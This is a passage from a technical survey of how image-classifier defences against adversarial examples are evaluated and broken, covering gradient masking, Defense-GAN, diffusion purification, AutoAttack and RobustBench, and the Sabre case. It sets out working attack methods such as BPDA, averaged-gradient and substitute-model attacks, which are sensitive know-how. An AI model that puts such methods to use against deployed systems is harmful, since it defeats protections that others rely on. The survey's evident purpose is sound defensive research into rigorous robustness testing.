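The other remedy is a change of variables, or reparameterisation. Suppose the defence g moves every input to the nearest image that a generator h can produce from a short list of numbers z. The attacker searches over z instead of over pixels and submits the image h(z). Since the generator can already produce that image, the defence should leave it alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z), and therefore f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

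The attacker no longer needs a gradient through the long computation, only through the classifier and one pass of the generator. A penalty on the distance between h(z) and the original image keeps the change small. The method depends on the defence returning h(z) unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and does not do this.

### Testing with the training attack

Networks trained on single-step examples can end up resisting only the attack used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can happen even if the training attack was the strongest one available, because it may no longer be the strongest against a network trained to resist it. For example, thermometer encoding's training examples and main reported score both came from LS-PGA, an iterative attack.

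Using a different attack does not always lower a defence's measured accuracy. Cascade adversarial training combines single-step examples with iterative examples made on an earlier network. Its inventors tested it with a strong optimisation-based attack and reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, which Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully reduce. The published figure was sound, but the defence is weak, since training with PGD gives over 70% accuracy at the same ε.

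### A different norm or a larger budget

FGSM, BIM, RAND+FGSM and the usual substitute-model attack all search the same ℓ∞ cube. A defence with good gradients can withstand all four and still fail against a different kind of change. On CIFAR-10, changing one of the 3,072 colour values by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, while changing all of them by 8/255 gives about 1.74. The single change is smaller in ℓ2 but about 16 times too large for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so none of the four attacks can produce it. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

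Raising ε has a similar effect. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 lost most of its accuracy when attacked at ε = 0.2, and masked gradients are not needed to explain the drop.

A defence can fail against an attack outside its threat model without its robustness claim being false. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. Showing that it fails within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is useful but does not disprove the claim, because on CIFAR-10 changes of that size can have an ℓ2 distance of 5.5. Carlini and colleagues suggest also trying small rotations and shifts if a defence is claimed to be robust in general. An evaluator can search these by brute force, without using gradients, so gradient masking does not affect the search.

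### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each contradicts something that would be true if the attacks were working properly.

When an iterative attack does worse than FGSM at the same budget, it has probably become stuck, because it can reach any image that FGSM can. In Xie and colleagues' attack on 21 versions of each image, FGSM at a budget of 10 left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack left it with 62.9%. This gap may come from the attacks' different goals. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that crosses the boundary, and resizing can undo a tiny change more easily, while FGSM uses its whole budget. BIM at a budget of 10 would have been a fairer comparison.

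Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. Yet thermometer encoding and activation pruning both did worse against black-box attacks in their inventors' own results. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for an MNIST defence that uses random weights and spreads the network's sensitivity evenly over the pixels. One version scored 95.8% under white-box PGD but 59.8% on adversarial examples from a public collection. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that the network was probably obscuring its gradients.

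An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. The inventors' attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had no such limit but a success rate of 0%, so the attack must have been faulty.

Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses, because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear MNIST example. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting far from the image and, after each success, searching only at smaller distances. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also check that an error recurs, because a classifier that mislabels the clean image once in a thousand draws would produce about 100 apparent successes in 100,000 trials.

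Finally, a larger budget should help the attacker, because it includes every change that a smaller one allows. Bender and colleagues combined their method with adversarial examples made in advance, and PGD left the following accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.055 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Bender and colleagues' method with precomputed examples | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

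The nearly flat row suggests that masking was a problem on CIFAR-10. They concluded that it was not, because white-box attacks did more damage there than black-box ones. Their main CIFAR-10 test took 40 steps of 0.001, and if they kept those settings here, no pixel could move by more than 0.04. That limit could explain why accuracy did not fall at the two largest budgets, but not why it barely changed between 0.015 and 0.035.

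### A defence that passes all five

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs can indicate masking but their absence does not rule it out, and they gave a counterexample.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) introduced a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations during training and at test time. The amount of noise in each layer is learned during training. Ordinary training reduces the noise almost to zero, so the method also needs adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network with noisy weights scored 54.5% under FGSM and 45.9% under seven steps of PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be.

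Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training for both. They then repeated the attacks on the noisy network with gradients averaged over 25 draws. These are the accuracies at ε = 4/255 for a ResNet-50 with one noise setting per layer:

| Attack | Without noise | With noise | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
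| None | 78.1% | 82.0% | not applicable |
| FGSM | 61.7% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add almost 10 points of accuracy under PGD. Averaging the gradients removed the whole gain and left the network about 6 points less accurate than the one without noise. In all 16 tested combinations of network, noise and budget, the noisy network did worse than its noise-free counterpart under PGD with averaged gradients.

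The table also shows that the noise weakened FGSM by 9.5 points and PGD by 9.7. PGD therefore remained the stronger attack, and the warning sign of FGSM outperforming PGD did not appear. Comparing attacks with one another cannot reveal an obstacle that weakens them all about equally.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues take the claim that the defence passes all five tests from the original paper, but report the failure under averaged gradients on different networks and a different dataset. In their own experiments, they confirm only that PGD beats FGSM. Running all five tests on the ImageNet networks would have been more convincing. Still, Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

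The signs are still useful. If one appears in a fair comparison, either the defence masks its gradients or the attack has a fault, and in both cases the reported accuracy is probably too high. The signs can also help to repair the attack. When a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether the images concerned have anything in common and finding out why the white-box attack failed on them. For random defences, Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack, though they acknowledge that it may still miss some masking.

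## Defense-GAN: how one defence passed these attacks and what later attacks found

Defense-GAN kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM, RAND+FGSM and a powerful optimisation-based attack. Later attacks cut its accuracy to 55% and then to 3%. The original results contained signs that the white-box attacks were not working.

### Replacing each image with a generated one

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. This training teaches the generator to produce realistic images.

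Samangouei and colleagues trained a GAN on unmodified images. To classify a new image x, their defence looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so it takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points and keeps the closest image. The starts matter a great deal. In one test with 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70.4% with a single start and 98.1% with ten.

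They expected a generator trained on clean digits to reproduce a clean digit almost exactly but not an adversarial perturbation, so the search should remove the perturbation. This depends on when the search stops, as these accuracies for one MNIST classifier show:

| Gradient steps (10 starts) | Clean images | FGSM on a substitute, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
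| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With 1,600 steps, the generator reproduces clean digits better but also begins to reproduce the perturbation.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and BIM fix a budget and raise the loss within it. The attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In the form that Samangouei and colleagues used, it minimises

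‖δ‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The function f measures how far the image is from being misclassified. For an attacker who accepts any wrong label, it is

f(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − highest other logit, −κ)

where Z_y is the logit of the true class. Suppose κ is 0, the true class has a logit of 8 and the next highest is 5. Then f is 3 for the original image, and it drops to 0 once another class takes the lead. After that, only the length of δ matters, so the attack starts to shrink the perturbation.

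The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose a change of length 3 would fool the network. With c = 0.5, the total is 1.5 for the original image and 3 for the changed one, so minimising the total favours leaving the image alone. With c = 10, the totals are 30 and 3, so minimising favours the change. An evaluator should therefore try several values of c. As *Stochastic Substitute Training* explains, a positive κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by κ, which takes a larger perturbation but makes the example more likely to transfer.

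Samangouei and colleagues used c = 100 and 100 iterations. The largest possible ℓ2 distance between two MNIST images is 28, so at this setting, reducing the logit gap by 0.28 outweighs any possible distortion. The attack could therefore change the image almost without limit and should have fooled every network on every image. But two of their four undefended networks still had 14.1% and 12.6% accuracy, so the attack had not converged even without a defence. They may have used too few iterations or too large a learning rate (10, for pixels that range from 0 to 1).

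### Reading the MNIST results

The white-box attackers knew the classifier, the generator and even the random starting points. They computed gradients by unrolling the search, treating each of its 200 steps as an extra layer of the network. FGSM used ε = 0.3, and RAND+FGSM used the same ε with r = 0.05. For the black-box test, an attacker trained a substitute from 150 seed images and ran FGSM on it, also at ε = 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues left out BIM because they considered their selection of attacks broad enough.

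These are the accuracies of four classifiers protected by Defense-GAN, each trained on reconstructed images. B and E are two substitute architectures.

| Classifier | FGSM | RAND+FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Substitute B | Substitute E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| C | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| D | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

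The black-box attack reduced accuracy more than any white-box attack on all four classifiers. On classifier A, FGSM produced an error rate of 1.2% with the defended model's own gradients and up to 8.6% with a substitute's. The black-box test left out the 150 seed images, but these are only 1.5% of the test set, too few to explain the gap. Without the defence, white-box FGSM was the stronger attack, as is normal. It left classifier A with 21.7% accuracy, compared with at least 54.3% under the substitute attack. The defence had therefore made the white-box gradients less useful to an attacker than gradients from a substitute built with little information about the model.

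The gap was much wider on Fashion-MNIST, where classifier A kept 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 58.6% and 47.9% under the two substitute attacks, all at ε = 0.3. A perturbation of that size makes many of these pictures hard even for people to recognise, so low scores are expected and the 87.9% is surprising.

The white-box figures are therefore too high. The substitute attack took only a single step on a model trained on very little data, so 91.4% is still an upper bound, though a tighter one than 98.8%.

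The white-box attacks may have caused no errors. In the table of gradient steps, accuracy was 98.6% when clean images were replaced with ones generated using 200 steps, about the same as classifier A's accuracy under attack. This comparison is indirect because the table describes a different classifier, and Samangouei and colleagues do not give classifier A's accuracy on clean images after the search.

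The same omission weakens the Defense-GAN paper's argument that a longer search makes the defence more robust. Classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 gradient steps to 98.8% with 200. But a longer search also improves accuracy on clean images, by about 6 points in the paper's table of gradient steps, so better reconstructions could explain the entire rise.

### What RAND+FGSM added

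On the defended networks, RAND+FGSM and FGSM gave almost identical scores. This says little about masking, because both attacks used a gradient through the same 200 steps and a random start does not repair it. The comparison is more informative for the other networks in the study:

| Classifier | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, RAND+FGSM | Adversarially trained, FGSM | Adversarially trained, RAND+FGSM |
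|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 17.9% | 65.1% | 77.4% |
| B | 2.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| C | 33.1% | 10.3% | 78.6% | 90.7% |
| D | 3.8% | 5.0% | 73.2% | 53.9% |

The networks' adversarial training used FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. Adding the random step lowered accuracy by 19 points on classifier D, which is strong evidence that the gradient at the original image was misleading. It raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on A, B and C, as expected if the loss is fairly smooth.

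However, the pattern on A, B and C does not prove that those networks had good gradients. A random step of 0.05 may have been too small to leave the misleading region, or the gradients may have been poor everywhere nearby. BIM or PGD at ε = 0.3 would have been a better test.

The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the adversarially trained networks to between 1.0% and 28.0% accuracy, and Samangouei and colleagues concluded that adversarial training generalises poorly to other attacks. But the attack had no effective limit on perturbation size, so these low scores don't measure how robust the networks were at ε = 0.3, and Defense-GAN's 98.9% accuracy under the same attack is suspicious. The comparison also used a weak form of adversarial training. Classifier B kept only 6.0% accuracy under the attack used to train it, whereas the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% under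 their strongest attack at the same ε.

### Adversarial examples that the generator can produce

Defense-GAN relies on its generator being unable to produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues tested this by searching over z for an image G(z) that was close to a given test digit but that the classifier got wrong. They started from the z that best reproduced the digit and ran 50,000 iterations, which took less than a minute per image. The search succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for ordinary adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, so the generator did make the attacker's task somewhat harder.

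A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. The real one usually changes them slightly, and this inaccuracy protects it because the classifier often labels the changed images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defence with BPDA, which replaces the search with a simpler function when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%.

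Athalye and colleagues give the budget for that result as 0.0051, but this is the ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels, 784, so the actual distance is about 4.0. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 used for FGSM allows ℓ2 distances of up to 8.4, but it forbids changing 16 pixels from black to white, which is a distance of 4.0. The 55% therefore does not directly refute the 98.8% that Defense-GAN scored under FGSM, but it does refute the 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also used the ℓ2 norm and could make changes of any size.

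### Substitutes that needed no gradient from the defence

*Stochastic Substitute Training* attacked Defense-GAN without backpropagating through it. The attacker adds various amounts of random noise to the test images, records the defended model's logits for them, and trains a substitute to match those logits. The attacker then runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute and checks each resulting candidate against the real defence.

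With four substitutes, this attack fooled Defense-GAN on 12 of 15 images, at an average ℓ2 distance of 4.00. It was slow because Defense-GAN ran its full search for every query. The generator also removed much of the added noise, so the logits varied too little for the substitutes to learn much from them.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* also reports a simpler attack that did better. The attacker trained an ordinary classifier on very noisy digits with their correct labels, without querying the defence. The attacker then tested candidates against a faster version of the defence (30 steps, one start) before testing them against the full version. Each example had to fool the defence three times in a row. The attack succeeded on all 100 images tried, at an average distance of 3.23.

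Samangouei and colleagues had also proposed rejecting any image that the generator reproduces badly. All 100 adversarial examples passed that check too. Their largest reconstruction error was 0.0431, below the 0.0536 threshold needed to accept every correctly classified clean image.

Defense-GAN had kept over 90% accuracy against most of the original substitute attacks, so the choice of attack run on the substitute evidently matters a great deal. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later attack had no fixed budget and could test many candidates per image.

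### The overpowered attack

Athalye and colleagues had found adversarial examples among the generator's images, but these stopped being adversarial when the defence moved each image slightly. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) solved this by searching for images that stay adversarial after a small shift.

Their "overpowered" attack originally searched for any two generated images that look alike but receive different labels. Against Defense-GAN, one of the two has to be a real test image, so they adapted the attack:

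1. Start from the z whose image is closest to the test digit.
2. Add 100 random shifts of a fixed length σ to G(z) and average the Carlini-Wagner loss over them.
3. Change z to make misclassification more likely on average.
4. Increase the penalty on distance whenever G(z) is further from the digit than the budget allows.
5. Repeat, and keep the best result from several restarts.

The random shifts represent the defence's inaccuracy. With σ = 0.5 and the ℓ2 budget of about 4.0, the attack reduced accuracy to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

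That figure is for the version of Defense-GAN that Athalye and colleagues had attacked, which took 20,000 gradient steps. To address the possible objection that such a long search reproduces more of the perturbation, Jalal and colleagues also attacked the original version, with 200 steps and 10 starts. This version's results vary more from run to run, so they tried values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits this attack with breaking the defence.

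### Purification with diffusion models

Researchers now call defences of this kind adversarial purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the input with random noise:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

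It then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. A smaller α means more noise. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, but too much of it also erases the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as noise increases, but this does not guarantee that any particular image receives the right label.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra training data. Nie and colleagues also compared purifiers on photographs of faces, attacking them with BPDA with averaged gradients. A GAN-based purifier that used a search like Defense-GAN's kept 10.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 90.6%.

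Computing DiffPure's gradient is difficult because an ordinary backward pass must keep every denoising step in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation that runs the process in reverse. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this method because its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that vanishing or exploding gradients and high randomness make AutoAttack less effective.

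*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (2024) use gradient checkpointing instead. The attacker stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes longer but should give the exact gradient. *FlowPure* (2025) describes the robustness of diffusion purification as frequently overestimated.

Another problem was how evaluators counted successful attacks. DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same image can receive different labels. Most evaluations purified the final adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the image. If an image has a 30% chance of fooling the model each time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

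### DiffBreak

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in the earlier gradient code, including the checkpointing versions. For example, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. With corrected gradients, and still only one purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 48%, compared with 62% in an earlier evaluation. This is well below the 65.2% for adversarial training in the original comparison.

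They then purified each image ten times and scored the results in two ways. The strict score counts an image as correct only if all ten labels are right. The other score uses a majority vote over the ten labels, which they propose as a better way to use the defence. The table covers DiffPure and GDMP, a similar defence that also steers the denoising towards the input, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

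| Defence | Attack | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure | Full gradient, DiffHammer's code | 36.9% | not given |
| DiffPure | Full gradient, corrected | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | None | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP | Full gradient, DiffHammer's code | 31.1% | not given |
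| GDMP | Full gradient, corrected | 7.0% | 16.8% |

About 90% of clean images pass the strict count, so it is not in itself unfair to the defence. In the older code, the supposedly exact gradient did worse than BPDA's approximation, which suggests a fault. But the older full-gradient figures come from PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so better gradients may not explain the whole difference. DiffHammer's own attack strategy gives a cleaner comparison, with DiffPure's strict accuracy falling from 22.7% to 10.2% when the gradients were corrected.

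Kassis and colleagues argue that special strategies such as DiffHammer's are unnecessary once the gradients are right, and they attribute small differences under the strict count to chance. But on DiffPure, DiffHammer's strategy failed on 26 images and the standard attack failed on 44, a rather large difference to dismiss. On GDMP, the standard attack did slightly better under the strict count and clearly better under majority voting, so it makes sense to run both.

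BPDA is especially misleading when the defence uses voting. DiffPure kept 72.3% accuracy under BPDA, almost twice its accuracy under the corrected attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's usual stand-in for the defence, the identity function. It suits blurring and JPEG compression, which return nearly the same image, but diffusion models substantially change even clean images. Researchers still use BPDA because it takes less computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it for its adaptive test, so its results may be too favourable to the defence.

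The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Computing gradients through this kind of guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The original attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 25.8% with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Only 2.7% of images received the right label all 128 times.

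Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which are harder for the added noise to hide. It limits a measure of how different two images look to people, rather than the change to each pixel. Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures undermine the claim that DiffPure protects against unfamiliar kinds of attack, but they do not measure robustness at 8/255 because the attack does not obey the ℓ∞ budget.

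*TARO* (2026) likewise reports 0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack, and much higher accuracy for its own purifier. TARO purifies images by optimisation, as Defense-GAN did, so the attack may again have had poor gradients. TARO also resisted adversarial examples made against DiffPure, but an attacker who targets TARO itself might find more effective ones.

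## Stronger evaluations: attack ensembles and attacks designed for the defence

A defence's score can fall sharply when an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Suppose that, in a test set of ten images, attack A fools the model on images 1 to 3, attack B on images 4 to 6 and attack C on images 7 to 9. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, so the average is also 70%. Together, the attacks fool the model on nine of the ten images, so robust accuracy is at most 10%.

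If all three attacks had fooled the same three images, the combined figure would have stayed at 70%. The totals for each attack are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to record the result for each image.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this rule into AutoAttack. They wanted a test with no settings to choose, because researchers had often chosen them badly, even when trying to follow published guidelines. AutoAttack has four parts:

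| Part | What it looks for | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | Nine wrong labels, one at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

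The nine target labels are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and the target as a flat surface and looks for a nearby point on the other side. Square Attack is the only attack in the ensemble that doesn't use gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, so at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise it to avoid a cut. It also halves the step size if there was no cut at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found has not increased since. After each cut, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255,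 seven cuts shrink the step from 16/255 to 0.125/255, so the attack moves from a broad search to a very fine one.

The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the step size did. Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD. With the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, the averages were 48.5% and 50.5%.

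The DLR loss is

−(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where Z_y is the logit of the true class. If the true class has a logit of 8 and the next two have 5 and 2, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication pushes the true class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to 0. A network with very large logits can therefore defeat an attack based on cross-entropy without being any more robust.

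### What AutoAttack changed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network whose developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.03 points higher than they had reported.

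These are some of the accuracies, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Cross-entropy APGD | DLR APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues), MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
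| Bilateral training (Wang and Zhang), CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| A replacement for cross-entropy in training, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the PGD-trained networks, the four attacks mostly succeed on the same images, so combining them lowers accuracy by only a fraction of a point. On the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. FAB left the k-winners-take-all network at its clean accuracy of 79.3%, while Square Attack found most of the errors that the attacks caused. An evaluator who used only one of the four attacks could have overestimated a network's accuracy by as much as 89 points.

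Simpler checks can miss that a defence's accuracy is overstated. Wang and Zhang compared FGSM with and without a random start, which exposes some masked gradients, yet the accuracy they reported for their own defence was about twice that later measured with AutoAttack.

AutoAttack also worked against some randomised defences. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on such defences, some of them on the same network at two perturbation budgets, and averaged 20 gradients at each attack step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

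### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The network is very large, dates from 2024, and was adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading network at the same ε had 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

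Defences have improved, but slowly. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0% on the CIFAR-10 list, and the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The top network on the list still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images.

The corrected scores show where AutoAttack is too lenient. MeanSparse, a component that someone can add to a finished network, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. AutoAttack suggested that it made three leading networks more robust. When evaluators ran APGD with BPDA, which supplies a usable gradient for the new component, each network turned out slightly less accurate than before the addition:

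| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Without that correction, a MeanSparse network would lead the CIFAR-10 list.

Another entry added a layer based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when evaluators added a simple transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on the original network. The accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network in the earlier table fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times.

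### Random ensembles

RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but researchers can still test them with AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a randomised defence for which this test gives badly wrong results.

Researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser's weights, using adversarial training for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The combined network kept its clean accuracy, and 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered it by only a few points. Yet a variant of BPDA made it misclassify almost every time. The gradients were useless to an attacker even though the denoiser contained no rounding and no long computation, the usual causes of masking.

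Square Attack could still find some of the errors, so Boytsov and colleagues trained three such networks and chose one at random for each prediction. The random choice disrupts Square Attack's comparisons between queries, while the masking defeats the gradient attacks. With adversarially trained classifiers, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

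When AutoAttack detects that a model is random, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss, and suggests its version for random models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it lacks the one part of the package that can handle gradient masking. The package has a known remedy for randomness and another for masking, but no standard version of AutoAttack handles both.

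### The Sabre case

Sabre, which Diallo and Patras presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters an image to remove perturbations and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They tested it with FGSM, PGD, PGD with averaged gradients, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

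*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found several warning signs in Sabre's results. Sabre scored about 93% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image grey. Its accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.6% without an attack to 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD.

The cause was a single line of evaluation code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, replacing the filter's usable gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was below 5%. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 7 reduced this to 0%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

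Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked and released new code, which Carlini attacked in turn. This happened three times:

| Release | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third | A rounding step with a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
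| Fourth | Gradient steps that raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

Carlini had to train the network for the second CIFAR-10 result because the inventors had not yet released theirs. On MNIST, the second release rounded every pixel to black or white. Earlier research had found that attacks succeed only 13% of the time against such rounding alone. Carlini offers no firm explanation for the reversed gradient in the fourth release.

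BPDA weakened the attack on the first release but made it effective on the second. Whether to use it depended on what the code did, so no fixed rule would have worked for both.

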